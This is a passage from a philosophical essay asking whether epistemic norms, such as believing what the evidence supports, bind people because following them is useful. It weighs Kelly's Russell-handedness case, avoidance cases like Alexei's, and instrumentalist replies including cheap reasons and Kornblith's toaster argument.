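# Why epistemic norms seem to bind even when breaking them would pay, and whether the explanation must be collective

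## Epistemic norms and the idea that they bind because they are useful

An epistemic norm is a rule about what to believe or how to inquire. People constantly apply such rules to one another but rarely state them as rules. Someone who decides on the first rumour that a colleague is a thief will be told that you shouldn't jump to conclusions, and someone who repeats a hoax will be told that you can't believe everything on the internet. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, list many such remarks, including that a person had no right to believe a ship seaworthy. These remarks criticise believing in the way that "you shouldn't have hit him" criticises acting. They apply even when the belief turns out, by luck, to be true.

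Philosophers put the rules more abstractly. They say that people should believe what their evidence supports, should not believe things they can see to be inconsistent, and should believe only what they know. Willoughby, in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, adds a rule against changing one's beliefs arbitrarily. These rules are not equivalent. A juror deceived by skilled forgers may believe what the evidence supports and still believe something false. Since nobody can know a falsehood, the juror follows the evidence rule but breaks the knowledge rule. Epistemologists argue over which rule is right. Why any of them should bind anybody is a separate dispute, and its usual example is the evidence rule.

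Much of that dispute concerns normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of a belief or an action, as opposed to its causes. In *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, Worsnip imagines a conversation in July 2022 with somebody who believes that the pandemic will be completely over by the following summer. Worsnip asks what reason there is to believe this, and the person replies that the thought is comforting. The person has misunderstood the question, because Worsnip was asking for evidence, the standard example of an epistemic reason. The comfort is a practical reason, if it counts in favour of the belief at all.

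### Why anyone ought to comply

A person can know what a rule requires without knowing whether there is any reason to follow it. A dinner guest, for example, may know which fork goes with the fish and still reasonably wonder whether it matters. The same question arises about rules for responding to evidence. Philosophers call this the question of the source of epistemic normativity, where "normativity" means the authority of rules and reasons.

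Grajner (2026), in *The Source of Epistemic Normativity*, takes up a demanding version of the question that goes back to Hilary Kornblith. Kornblith wrote in 1993 that telling someone their belief is unjustified gives them a reason to drop it, and that a theory of epistemic norms has to explain why they should care. Nolfi (2026), in *Explaining the Normative Significance of Epistemic Evaluation*, likewise takes it as given that we ordinarily think epistemic criticism bears on what we ought to believe, all things considered.

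Some philosophers deny that epistemic reasons are genuinely normative. Callahan's *Why are Epistemic Reasons Normative?* (2023) accepts that they are, but describes two ways of denying it. Some hold that the only normative reasons for belief are practical or moral, and that these usually happen to favour believing what is likely to be true. Others compare epistemic reasons to the rules of an institution, which have force for people who take up the institution's point of view but leave open whether anyone ought to take it up.

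How much a theory has to explain also depends on what kind of requirement epistemic norms are. A hypothetical requirement applies only to people with a certain goal, as "book by Friday" applies to people who want to travel at the weekend. A categorical requirement applies whether or not they have the goal. Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, draws a similar distinction between reasons. That the Mets are in the playoffs is a reason to buy tickets only for people whose interests the game would serve, whereas Mary's pain is a reason for anyone to help her. Evidence seems to be like Mary's pain, since evidence that the earth is round looks like a reason for anyone who has it to believe this, even if they have no interest in planets. "Categorical" has a weaker and a stronger sense. An inescapable norm applies to people whatever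 they want, and a strongly categorical norm also gives them a reason to comply whatever they want. At first sight, the norms of belief look categorical in both senses.

### Three answers

Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that epistemic norms have their force because following them serves some goal. The argument is that whatever people want, such as keeping a job or crossing the road safely, they generally do better with an accurate picture of the world, and following the evidence is their best way of getting one. So they have reason to follow the evidence, and it is the same kind of reason a walker has to carry a map. In the usual version, individual instrumentalism, the goals that matter are the believer's own, while in social instrumentalism, which Hannon and Woodard defend, they are the goals of a community whose members rely on what they tell one another.

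Non-instrumentalism is the view that epistemic norms have force of their own, whether or not they are useful. Sharadin calls it intrinsicalism and describes its central claim as a brute truth, meaning that nothing deeper explains why there is a reason to believe in accord with the evidence. Non-instrumentalists can agree that following the evidence is useful, but they deny that this usefulness gives the evidence its authority.

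Worsnip tries to make the brute truth seem less arbitrary by grouping belief with fear, hope, regret and admiration, attitudes that their objects can merit or fail to merit. A growling tiger that is about to pounce merits fear, even if tigers can smell fear and being afraid will make an attack more likely. In roughly the same way, a proposition with strong evidence behind it merits belief. Worsnip calls such attitudes "fitting" and holds that whatever bears on whether an attitude is fitting is a reason for or against it, whatever anybody's goals are. Instrumentalists claim to unify reasons for belief with reasons for action. Worsnip replies that they then owe a similar account of reasons for fear and regret, and that it is implausible that all human beings have the goal of fearing exactly what is fearsome. This is a good reply to the claim of unity, but it is less persuasive to somebody who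 doubts that fittingness carries authority by itself, because that person can raise the same doubt about fear of the tiger.

Constitutivists trace the binding force of epistemic norms to the nature of belief. They hold that belief by its nature aims at truth, and that a state of mind without this aim would be something else, such as a wish or a supposition. Nobody can plan or act without beliefs, so nobody can opt out of the aim, and the norms that serve it bind everyone. "Aims" is a metaphor, since, as the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood put it, "Beliefs are not little archers armed with little bows and arrows." Constitutivists therefore explain the aim in other ways, for example as the function of belief, as filtering blood is the function of the liver, or as something that believers themselves pursue.

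The persistent difficulty for constitutivism is that an activity's aim sets a standard for it without giving a reason to meet that standard. In *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals*, Carter gives the example of an assassin's shot, which may be excellent as a shot, skilful and on target, though the assassin had no reason to fire it. Carter treats beliefs the same way. They are attempts at truth, but a belief's being a good attempt does not imply that anyone has a reason to hold it. This account gives epistemic standards without the authority that constitutivists hoped to explain. Hannon and Woodard doubt that constitutivism can succeed, but they do not try to refute it, because their aim is to repair instrumentalism. Among other proposals, Grajner's traces the authority of epistemic norms to the identities under which people value themselves, and ultimately to the value of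 humanity.

### Usefulness as content and usefulness as authority

Instrumentalism, as described so far, is a claim about why epistemic norms bind. Philosophers also use the name for a claim about what those norms require, and Côté-Bouchard shows in *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* that several leading writers slide from one claim to the other.

Norm-instrumentalism, in Côté-Bouchard's terms, is the claim that the content of epistemic norms is instrumental. They require, permit or favour taking the means to one's epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, and to be epistemically rational just is to take those means. Source-instrumentalism is a claim about the authority of these norms. It holds that we have normative reason to conform to them because, and insofar as, doing so is a means to our ends, whatever those are.

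A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Somebody might hold that epistemic rationality consists in taking the means to true belief, but that we ought to be rational in this way because God commands it or because true belief is good in itself. This is instrumentalism about content without instrumentalism about authority. Somebody else might accept instrumentalism about authority but not about content, holding that the norms are plain duties that don't involve goals (follow the evidence, avoid contradictions), and that we have reason to observe them because doing so gets us what we want, perhaps a reputation as a top scientist. Côté-Bouchard draws a comparison with a law that applies only to adults. Being an adult is a condition for the law to apply, but whether any adult has a reason to obey it is a further question.

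Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, defends a related view about the content of epistemic norms, on which they rule out wishful thinking because beliefs formed that way are unlikely to be true. This is a plausible explanation of why the norms are as they are, but by itself it gives someone who does not care about the truth of the matter no reason to comply.

The distinction affects which ends an instrumentalist can appeal to. Norm-instrumentalists can appeal only to epistemic ends, because on their view rationality is epistemic only when it serves such ends; taking the means to a pay rise is practical rationality. Source-instrumentalists can appeal to any end, including health, money and friendship. Like source-instrumentalism, the proposal that epistemic norms bind because they serve a community concerns the norms' authority, and so do the best-known arguments for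 instrumentalism.

### Why instrumentalism attracts

Hardly anyone denies that believing what the evidence supports is generally useful. A true belief about how to get something helps a person to get it, and any other true belief may one day serve as a premise in working out how to get something. The American philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar point about evolution, writing that creatures that persistently draw the wrong conclusions from experience have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce. If following epistemic norms is this useful, their usefulness is an obvious candidate for explaining their authority.

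Quine also supplied the second attraction. He wanted epistemology to become part of natural science, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that science describes how people form beliefs but doesn't settle how they ought to. In a passage that Côté-Bouchard quotes, Quine calls normative epistemology "a branch of engineering", the technology of getting at the truth or, more cautiously, of predicting. An engineer who says that a bridge ought to have thicker cables means that it will fall down without them. Once we state the goal, the "ought" becomes an ordinary claim about how to achieve it, which science can investigate.

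Côté-Bouchard points out that this defence needs a claim about authority. If a naturalist replies to Kim only that epistemic norms require us to take the means to true belief, Kim's sympathisers can ask whether science can discover that we ought to take the means to our ends. To answer, the naturalist has to say where the requirement's authority comes from, and the view that it comes from our ends is source-instrumentalism.

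Worsnip doubts that even this removes any mystery. The non-instrumentalist's basic principle is that you have a strong reason to believe something when your evidence supports it. The instrumentalist's is that you have a strong reason to believe something when believing it would further your goals. These principles have the same form, so it is not clear why a naturalist should find one acceptable and the other mysterious. Instrumentalists also need facts about what the evidence supports, and they do not derive those facts from anyone's goals. Several philosophers also deny that merely adopting a goal gives a person a reason to pursue it, and Côté-Bouchard leaves source-instrumentalists to show that it does.

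Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, concedes that the appeal to naturalism will not move opponents. Cowie's own argument, the argument from coincidence, starts from something that they already accept. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Forming beliefs in accordance with the evidence is of great practical use, and this usefulness is by itself a reason to do it.
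2. According to non-instrumentalists, there is also a reason of a purely epistemic kind to believe in accordance with the evidence. It is a brute fact and does not depend on the usefulness.
3. So two independent sources of reasons favour the very same way of forming beliefs.
4. Nothing in non-instrumentalism explains why they should agree, which leaves what Cowie calls an "embarrassing coincidence".
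5. Instrumentalists have no coincidence to explain, because on their view the usefulness is the source of the epistemic reason.

If the norm of following the evidence is a brute fact, it is a coincidence that it attaches to something useful, when it might have attached to comfort or to the opinions of one's grandparents. Evidence points towards truth and truth is useful, but that explains only why evidence is worth following, not why a brute norm attaches to it. Cowie considers responses on the non-instrumentalist's behalf and rejects them. A view like Worsnip's seems to me better placed than an appeal to brute fact, because if belief is the kind of attitude that evidence makes fitting, the norm could hardly have attached to comfort. Usefulness might then explain why creatures like us have beliefs at all, and the nature of belief might explain why evidence governs them.

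The argument is also limited by the agreement it starts from, and following the evidence is generally, but not always, useful.

If epistemic norms have authority because they are useful, they should lose that authority when following them isn't useful. But we still criticise people who believe against their evidence even when the belief benefits them, an objection Thomas Kelly raised against instrumentalism in 2003. Instrumentalists must either find a benefit that such people have overlooked or explain why the norms seem to bind them without one.

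## Cases in which following the evidence does the believer no good

Kelly directed his 2003 objection at instrumentalists who appeal to the believer's own goals. On their view, he wrote, a reason exists only because the person who has it "possesses a certain goal or goals". Since people want different things, their reasons for belief should then differ too. Kelly thought that reasons for belief clearly do not vary in this way, and he used himself as the example.

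He does not care whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and he means this strictly. He would not prefer a true belief about it to no belief, or even to a false one, and nothing else that he wants depends on it. Then he happens on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed. Kelly holds that he now has strong epistemic reasons to believe it. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, quote the passage at length, and it comes to this argument:

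1. If instrumentalism is true, a person has an epistemic reason to believe something only if believing it would serve some goal of that person's.
2. No goal of Kelly's would be better served by a true belief about Russell's handedness, or worse served by a false one.
3. So, if instrumentalism is true, Kelly has no epistemic reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, however good the evidence.
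4. But once Kelly has strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he does have strong epistemic reasons to believe it.
5. So instrumentalism is false.

The reasoning is valid, so instrumentalists have to reject step 1, 2 or 4. Social instrumentalists can reject step 1, because they do not think that the goals have to be the believer's own. Others reject step 2 because they suspect that a true belief about Russell would benefit Kelly after all. Step 4 is a judgement about the case, and a few philosophers reject it too. The argument is usually called the too-few-reasons objection because, at step 3, instrumentalism allows Kelly fewer reasons than he has.

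Kelly makes the problem harder by adding that his reasons are no different from those he would have had if he had wanted to know about Russell and gone looking. If two people read the same page of a biography, one writing a book about Russell and the other waiting for a train, they have the same evidence, and it seems to support the same belief equally strongly for both. An instrumentalist who found a tiny benefit for the traveller would have an answer to step 2, but would still have to explain why the traveller's reason is not tiny as well.

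### When believing the evidence does harm

Kelly's example is an indifference case, because believing that Russell was left-handed would do him neither good nor harm. In an avoidance case, believing what the evidence supports would damage something the believer wants. Côté-Bouchard adapts an example from Kelly in which Max has missed the last episode of his favourite television series and plans to watch the rerun after work. That morning, a colleague who assumes he has seen it shouts, "I told you Lucia would die!" Max now has excellent evidence that his favourite character dies, and believing it will spoil his evening.

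The stakes are higher in Hannon and Woodard's version of a case by the philosopher John Heil. Alexei values his marriage to Anna as much as anything, but he comes across very good evidence that she is having an affair. He knows that unless he believes she is faithful, he won't be able to help treating her coldly, and that this would lead to a divorce that would destroy him. So he convinces himself that she is faithful.

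Max has broken no norm when he hears the shout, and he probably can't help believing it, so the only question is whether he has a reason to believe it. Alexei does break a norm, and people could feel sorry for him and still criticise his belief. The size of the stake does not seem to matter, since saving a marriage makes a belief no better founded than saving an evening does. Hannon and Woodard make the same judgement about a mother whose evidence plainly shows that her son committed a crime, though she would be much better off believing him innocent.

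Kelly's case is easier for an instrumentalist to deal with than Alexei's. Nothing that Kelly wants counts against believing that Russell was left-handed, so even a small benefit would be reason enough to believe it, leaving only the puzzle about strength. Alexei may already have goals that a true belief would serve, such as protecting his savings or not being deceived. These goals would give him some reason to follow the evidence, but his marriage matters more to him, so on balance he does better to believe that Anna is faithful. Even after finding a benefit in following the evidence, then, the instrumentalist has to explain why we leave the marriage out when we judge Alexei's belief.

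Worsnip shows the difficulty with a more ordinary example. You get good evidence that you may soon lose your job. Believing it would help you by prompting you to look for another one, but it would also aggravate your anxiety disorder. If reasons for belief come from practical goals, then you have the same kind of reason on each side. Yet there is a sense of "ought" in which the evidence settles what you ought to believe and the anxiety is irrelevant. An instrumentalist who appeals to practical goals has trouble saying what that sense is.

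Even if we count only the goal of having true beliefs, following the evidence can conflict with it. Worsnip imagines an angel who offers you the power to discern the truth about everything else if you believe that 2+2=5. Accepting would give you far more true beliefs, but it would still be irrational to believe that 2+2=5. The epistemologist Richard Foley tried to avoid this problem by defining the goal as believing truths now, so that later gains don't count. Worsnip finds this ad hoc, because people who care about the truth are often willing to spend a long time looking for it.

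### The instrumentalist's dilemma

Hannon and Woodard argue that these cases pose a dilemma for instrumentalists. An instrumentalist who says that conforming to epistemic norms is always useful has to explain why it looks so bad for Max and Alexei. One who admits that it sometimes isn't has to explain why the norms seem to bind everyone anyway. Most instrumentalists have said that conforming is always useful and have looked for a benefit that the believer overlooks. Hannon and Woodard instead accept that Alexei gains nothing by following the evidence, and try to explain why the norm still seems to bind him.

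"Useful" here means useful to the believer. Somebody who admits that following the evidence does Alexei no good can still say that the norm is useful to the people around him, just as a speed limit can be useful to a town even when it makes one driver late. An instrumentalist could also accept that the norms lose their force whenever breaking them would benefit the believer. Hannon and Woodard reject this because we don't excuse people from their epistemic obligations when they say that they are indifferent to the truth.

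It is less clear what an instrumentalist has to show to explain why the norms seem to bind Alexei. Kelly's step 4 is about reasons. So is Sharadin's puzzle, which is that if the reason to follow the evidence depends on each person's idiosyncratic interests, nobody should expect it to be universal. On this reading, the norms seem to be strongly categorical, and an instrumentalist has to find Alexei a reason to comply or explain why he seems to have one when he doesn't. But people first notice that Alexei is believing badly and that they could criticise him for it. To explain that reaction, it might be enough to show that the norm is inescapable, meaning that it applies to him whatever he wants. A theory could show this without giving Alexei any reason to change his mind. Kelly would then say that the theory had missed the point, and the instrumentalist would have to reply that Kelly had read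 too much into an ordinary judgement.

### The non-instrumentalist's reading

Non-instrumentalists can accept what these cases seem to show. They think evidence gives a person a reason to believe simply because it is evidence. So Kelly has a reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, the traveller's reason is as strong as the biographer's, and Alexei epistemically ought to believe that Anna is having an affair, no matter how much the belief harms him. Hannon and Woodard agree that this is the view's main advantage, since it vindicates the impression that the norms have authority over everybody.

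A non-instrumentalist can still agree that Alexei does well to talk himself out of his suspicions, since doing so saves his marriage. They deny only that his new belief is rational, because he lacks good grounds for it. Worsnip takes a similar view of the angel's offer. He says there is a good sense in which you should try to get yourself to hold the irrational belief, given how much truth you would gain.

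But non-instrumentalists leave their central principle unexplained. Suppose Alexei asks why he should care what the evidence supports when caring will wreck his life. A non-instrumentalist who treats the principle as basic has no further answer. Hannon and Woodard call this a "brutely epistemic" truth, and Cowie thinks brute facts of this kind make the usefulness of evidence a coincidence. Worsnip would answer that the affair merits belief, as the tiger merits fear, but Alexei can accept this and still ask why he should have fitting beliefs when they will do him such harm.

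Non-instrumentalism's fit with the judgements is also not very surprising, because any theory that assumes evidence always gives people a reason to believe will agree that Kelly, Max and Alexei have one. The cases count against the claim that reasons for belief depend on the believer's goals, but they don't show what those reasons do depend on.

### Whether anything is ever completely useless

Some instrumentalists doubt that the cases are realistic. Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, points out that if Max is anything like a normal person, he won't want to upset his colleague by refusing to believe what the colleague says. Even if we stipulate that Max doesn't care about other people's feelings, he still won't want them to think him weird. If he doesn't care about that either, he may want a promotion or a party invitation, and seeming weird would lower his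 chances. To remove every reason, Willoughby ends up with a Max who cares only about getting through the day and watching his show, and an all-powerful god who ensures that following or ignoring the evidence has no effect on either.

Hannon and Woodard agree that people with no reason to follow the evidence are extremely rare. Such a person's belief would have to have no bearing on anything else they want, it could not encourage bad habits of thought where accuracy does matter to them, and they could have no interest in upholding the norms that make other people's word reliable. Ordinary people also seem to find the cases hard to accept. More than half of the participants in each of Müller and Díaz's two surveys rejected at least one of the stipulations, though participants still tended to share Kelly's verdict.

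Willoughby thinks this strangeness weakens the objection, because instrumentalism is meant as a claim about what epistemic reasons are, comparable to the claim that water is H2O. What people would say about a world with a meddling god is poor evidence against a claim of that kind. A single imaginary counterexample might refute instrumentalism if it were a definition of "epistemic reason", just as one married bachelor would refute the definition of "bachelor".

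This is a reasonable point about indifference cases, but it helps much less with avoidance cases. Many of the goals that Willoughby finds for Max are reasons to look as if he believes his colleague, which he could do by groaning and walking away. Even if they are reasons to believe, Max may care more about his evening. Cases like Alexei's are also common. People often have a great deal to gain from not believing that a partner is unfaithful, that a child has committed a crime or that they are seriously ill, so we don't need to imagine a god to find cases in which following the evidence does somebody more harm than good.

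### Having a reason to believe and having a reason to find out

A person's goals can settle which questions are worth investigating without settling what to believe once the evidence has turned up. Worsnip gives the example of unicycles in Mexico City. He has no significant reason to gather evidence about how many there are, but if someone gives him strong evidence that there are 5,327, he has a strong reason to believe it. It's easy to feel that Kelly has no reason to bother with Russell's handedness, and this may make instrumentalism look better than it should.

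The same example causes trouble for an obvious reply to Kelly, that everybody has a general goal of believing the truth. If Worsnip had that goal and instrumentalism were true, Worsnip would have a reason to go out and count the unicycles. The distinction also suggests that Max is free to avoid his colleagues all morning, or put his fingers in his ears, since neither involves believing anything against his evidence. The evidence rule applies to what he believes once he has heard the news.

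Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen has a more radical answer, which Worsnip discusses. Your evidence supports countless propositions you have never thought about, such as that either grass is green or the moon is made of paper. Nobody thinks you did anything wrong by not believing this until now. Steglich-Petersen concludes that evidence makes a belief permissible but not required. If reasons are considerations that help make something required, evidence is not typically a reason for belief, and step 4 of Kelly's argument is false.

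Worsnip gives two replies. First, reasons can make an option permissible without making it required. Somebody may be permitted to become either an artist or a doctor, but only because there are good reasons for each. Second, people who are already considering a question can't avoid taking some attitude to it. If they neither believe nor disbelieve the proposition, they are suspending judgement, which is a mistake when the evidence is decisive.

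The second reply is convincing about Alexei, who has thought about little else, but less so about Kelly, who could read a sentence about Russell's left hand without ever considering the question. But even if evidence permits belief without requiring it, instrumentalists have a related problem with beliefs that lack evidence. Hannon and Woodard describe someone who decides, on no basis, that there are 1,765,920 blades of grass in Central Park. The norms forbid this, yet it is hard to see which of the person's goals it will harm.

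### Whether a benefit can be a reason to believe

Philosophers disagree about whether the marriage gives Alexei any reason to believe that Anna is faithful, so his case may not be the conflict between two sets of reasons that it appears to be. In *Are epistemic reasons normative?*, Kiesewetter explains the usual distinction between the right and the wrong kind of reason for an attitude. A reason of the right kind bears on whether the attitude is correct, which for a belief means whether it is true. The benefits of having an attitude are reasons of the wrong kind, if they are reasons for it at all.

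Some philosophers think that the benefits of a belief are not reasons to hold it. On their view, Alexei has a reason to make himself go on believing in Anna, perhaps by never looking at her phone, but the marriage is not a reason to believe that she is faithful. This would count against an instrumentalist who thinks that each belief's usefulness is the reason for holding it. It would count less against one who thinks that usefulness explains why evidence is a reason. Similarly, drivers stop because the light is red, and the usefulness of traffic rules explains why a red light is a reason to stop, although few drivers think about that at the junction.

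The philosopher Susanna Rinard takes the opposite view, that only pragmatic reasons for belief are genuine. If so, Kelly's step 4 is false when nothing is at stake, and Alexei may have no genuine reason to believe what his evidence supports. Philosophers who accept both kinds of reason must explain how they combine. In *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper observe that philosophers have thought this problem intractable because the two kinds combine in different ways, and argue that a version of instrumentalism can help. If they are right, avoidance cases are not purely a problem for instrumentalists, because anyone who wants to say what Alexei should believe all things considered needs a way to weigh his marriage against the evidence.

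Barry Maguire and Jack Woods hold the intermediate view that there are epistemic reasons in all these cases, but only practical reasons have authority over what we ought to do or believe overall. Willoughby illustrates this with chess. Castling early may be the correct move if you want to win, but perhaps you shouldn't do it when teaching a beginner. Similarly, Alexei's belief is incorrect by the epistemic standard, but it may still be what he ought to believe overall.

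Kiesewetter argues against views of this type by elimination, starting from the premise that every reason is normative, motivating or explanatory. Epistemic reasons aren't motivating reasons, because you can have one and not be moved by it. They aren't explanatory reasons either, because a weather forecast is a reason to believe that it will rain but does not explain why it will rain. They must therefore be normative reasons. Somebody who thinks that chess gives people reasons of a further kind will say that the list is incomplete, and Kiesewetter concedes that committed opponents can escape the arguments, though doing so has drawbacks.

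Worsnip has an objection that is harder to escape. We can easily invent standards, such as a "counter-epistemic" standard that assesses beliefs by how well they serve the goal of believing falsehoods and avoiding truths. If Anna is having an affair, Alexei's belief does very well by this standard, but nobody would praise him for it. So anyone who compares epistemic reasons to the reasons in a game still has to explain why people criticise each other by the epistemic standard and ignore the opposite one.

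## Attempts to find a personal benefit in every case

Universal instrumentalists reject Kelly's premise that a true belief about Russell's handedness would serve none of his own goals. They hold that following epistemic norms would always serve some goal the believer has, even if the believer can't see how. Their claim must hold without exception, because Kelly's argument needs only one possible person who has reason to follow the evidence but no goal that doing so would serve.

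### Wanting the truth for its own sake

In 1987 Richard Foley suggested that the goal is truth itself. In a passage that Willoughby quotes, Foley says that perhaps nobody could lack the goal of now believing truths and not falsehoods, if we understand "goal" broadly, because the vast majority of us are curious about the world and want true beliefs for their own sake. On this view Kelly does want the truth about Russell's left hand, but only weakly.

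The epistemologist Ernest Sosa made a weaker claim, that we would prefer any belief of ours to be true rather than false, other things being equal. Many ordinary people seem to agree. Müller and Díaz gave people short stories about characters who had no wish to know some trivial fact, such as the official drink of Delaware, and asked whether the character preferred true beliefs about it to false ones. 69 of 189 people said yes in the first survey, and 106 of 301 did in the second.

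But universal instrumentalism needs everybody to have the preference, and Foley claimed curiosity only for the vast majority. Willoughby, following Sharadin, points out how unlikely such uniformity would be. Some people don't want to go on living and some don't like their own children, so there are probably a few who don't care at all whether their beliefs are true. Kornblith (1993), himself an instrumentalist, also doubts in *Epistemic Normativity* that all human beings share any particular goal. The philosopher Patrick Bondy, whom Hannon and Woodard quote, calls the insistence that everyone values every true belief "dogmatic and a little bit desperate".

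Even if everybody had Sosa's preference, it would explain very little. Most people would also rather win a game of chess than lose, other things being equal, yet we treat reasons to play good chess quite differently from reasons to believe the evidence. Willoughby concludes that something besides a mild preference must explain the difference.

Another option is that true belief is valuable whether or not anyone wants it. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, considers the true belief that a dust bunny on the floor last Tuesday was two inches long, and sees no reason to think that the world is better for containing it. Any value the belief did have would be tiny, and so would support only a very weak reason to hold it. But people often have strong reasons to believe things about matters just as dull.

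Côté-Bouchard proposed that all agents share a goal because of what an agent is. On this proposal, which Willoughby discusses, agents by their nature aim to act for genuine reasons, and following the evidence as a rule helps them to do so. Willoughby replies that people constantly mention their widely shared goals, such as getting healthy or rich, but almost nobody mentions a goal of acting for genuine reasons. So if agents must have this goal, most human beings are not agents in Côté-Bouchard's sense. This reply seems too quick. Somebody who sacks an employee over a false rumour may well be horrified to have done it for no good reason, which is roughly how a person with this goal would react to missing it. The proposal is weaker on the link between the goal and the evidence, because following the evidence does not serve the goal on every occasion.

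Worsnip finds a different idea in Foley's book and thinks it may be the best version of instrumentalism available. On this view, when we talk about someone's epistemic reasons, we suppose for the sake of discussion that the person wants the truth about the matter. Kelly has a strong epistemic reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, in the sense that he would have a strong reason to believe it if he wanted the truth about Russell.

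This idea avoids two problems that other versions face. The traveller and the biographer have equally strong epistemic reasons, because we suppose the same goal for both. Alexei's marriage is irrelevant, because the goal we suppose for him is truth alone. But the idea no longer gives either Kelly or Alexei a benefit, and it is open to Worsnip's objection about counter-epistemic standards, since we could equally suppose that Alexei wants to believe falsehoods.

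### Choosing between two toasters

Kornblith's own proposal does not depend on any particular goal. It grew out of a dispute with Stephen Stich, who argued in 1990 that we should judge a way of forming beliefs by how well it promotes whatever the person values for its own sake, such as health, happiness or their children's well-being. Kornblith objects that this leaves nothing distinctively epistemic. If somebody could bring about world peace by believing something on bad evidence, doing so would be worthwhile but the belief would still be epistemically improper, and Stich's standard does not let us say both.

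Kornblith then argues that Stich's standard would defeat its own purpose. In his example, somebody choosing between two toasters predicts the consequences of buying each one, puts a value on them and does some arithmetic. This is worthwhile only if the predictions, values and sums are accurate. A buyer who cared only about happiness, and whose mind produced whatever beliefs brought the most happiness, would predict whatever was most pleasant to expect from each toaster. The buyer would make the same kind of mistake about what matters and about the total, and would end up with a pleasant belief about which toaster is better but might well choose the wrong one.

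Anyone who wants anything has a practical reason to want a mind that gets things right. Kornblith adds that our standards for judging ways of forming beliefs must stay insulated from most of what we value, since we rely on those beliefs when we pursue it. The requirement is still hypothetical, because it depends on wanting something, but everyone wants something. It also allows for other virtues, such as speed, because a perfectly accurate calculation is little use if it arrives too late to act on.

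Unlike a mild preference for truth, this argument offers an explanation of why we ignore the marriage when we judge Alexei's belief. His own scheme depends on his being right that he couldn't hide his suspicions and that his coldness would lead to a divorce. If he had let his wishes settle those questions too, he might have concluded that he could hide his suspicions.

But Alexei lets his wishes settle only one question, and Kornblith's argument depends on the assumption that people can't be so selective. McGrath points out that Kornblith compares a mind producing mostly true beliefs with one producing mostly false ones. Someone could instead have accurate beliefs about approaching cars, steep drops and toasters, and flattering ones about their own popularity, politics or religion. That person might get more of what they wanted than someone who followed the evidence everywhere. McGrath leaves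 the question of whether people can form beliefs this selectively to empirical research. If they can't, following the evidence everywhere may be the best policy available to them.

McGrath also distinguishes the question of why we should care about having beliefs that generally meet epistemic norms from the question of why a particular piece of evidence is a reason to believe a particular proposition. Kornblith runs these together, and he has at least part of an answer to the first. Kelly's challenge concerns the second. Someone who picks a number for the blades of grass in Central Park may still have good beliefs about everyday things such as toasters.

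Müller and Díaz's first survey gives a little evidence that ordinary people do not have this sort of benefit in mind either. They asked participants whether ignoring the available information could lead the character to make bad decisions in future. The average answer was 4.3 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing. People who agreed were no more likely than others to think that the character ought to believe the trivial fact.

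### A small chance that the truth will help

Mark Schroeder suggested a way to connect even trivial truths with a person's goals. He asks whether Mary's wish for a new pair of shoes gives her any reason to avoid a false belief about how many moons Jupiter has. One mistake might lead to others, and those to more, until one of them stops her from getting the shoes. If so, her wish for shoes explains why she has a reason to believe any proposition only if it is true. Willoughby gives Max similar reasons. Someone he has a crush on may want to talk about the programme later that day, or a radio competition may include a question about who died in it.

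Willoughby calls these cheap reasons, because any chance of promoting any goal is enough to create one. Steglich-Petersen's *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief* reports Tristram McPherson's objection that they are too easy to find. Almost anything a person might do has some slight chance of helping or hindering some aim, and we don't usually count such a chance as a reason.

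Willoughby turns this into a more damaging argument. It does not depend on finding a case without cheap reasons:

1. Instrumentalists bring in cheap reasons to answer the too-few-reasons objection, by showing that people like Max have a reason to follow the evidence after all.
2. Flouting the evidence also has some chance of promoting a person's goals, so there are cheap reasons to do that too. We judge that Max has a reason to believe his colleague, but we don't judge that he has a reason to believe the opposite. Instrumentalists therefore owe an explanation of why we notice one set of cheap reasons and overlook the other.
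3. The explanation can't be that the reasons we notice are cheap, because the reasons we overlook are equally cheap.
4. Whatever does explain why we single out epistemic reasons will also explain why we judge that Max has one. It will therefore be an answer to the too-few-reasons objection in its own right.
5. So cheap reasons are redundant.

Schroeder offers the kind of explanation that step 2 requires. Roughly, he holds that the reasons people have just by engaging in a task matter more than other cheap reasons, and that believers have reasons to follow epistemic norms just by believing. Willoughby doubts this, but argues that it would not rescue cheap reasons even if it were true. On Schroeder's view, Max would have a reason to follow the evidence because he is a believer, whether or not it helped him in a radio competition.

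The fourth step seems the weakest, because explaining why people notice a reason doesn't explain why the reason exists. An instinctive fear of heights may explain why walkers notice cliffs, but the reason to keep back from the edge is that they could fall. Similarly, an instrumentalist could say that cheap reasons make our judgements about epistemic reasons true, while something else makes us attend to epistemic reasons. Willoughby objects to a similar separation in another theory by citing Russell's example of a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. If one thing causes our judgements and something unrelated makes them true, we are right only by luck.

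Schroeder's defenders might reply that the two things are related. We may attend to evidence because following it is so often useful, and a reason this easy to come by is just a very small piece of the same usefulness. This would make the luck less remarkable, but it doesn't explain how such a reason could be strong enough. A one-in-a-million chance of winning a radio competition could give Max *a* reason to believe his colleague, but it is hard to see how that reason could be as strong as the one he would have if he had wanted to know. A reason that weak would count for almost nothing against Alexei's marriage.

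### Following the evidence as a policy

Adam Leite, replying to Kelly in 2007, described how an instrumentalist could stop looking for a benefit in every case. According to *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013), Leite first separated what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. On this view, the evidence can support the claim that Russell was left-handed to the same degree for everybody, while what each person ought to believe depends on their goals. Kelly denied that there is such a gap, arguing that evidence is a normative notion, so having evidence that something is true already means having a reason to believe it.

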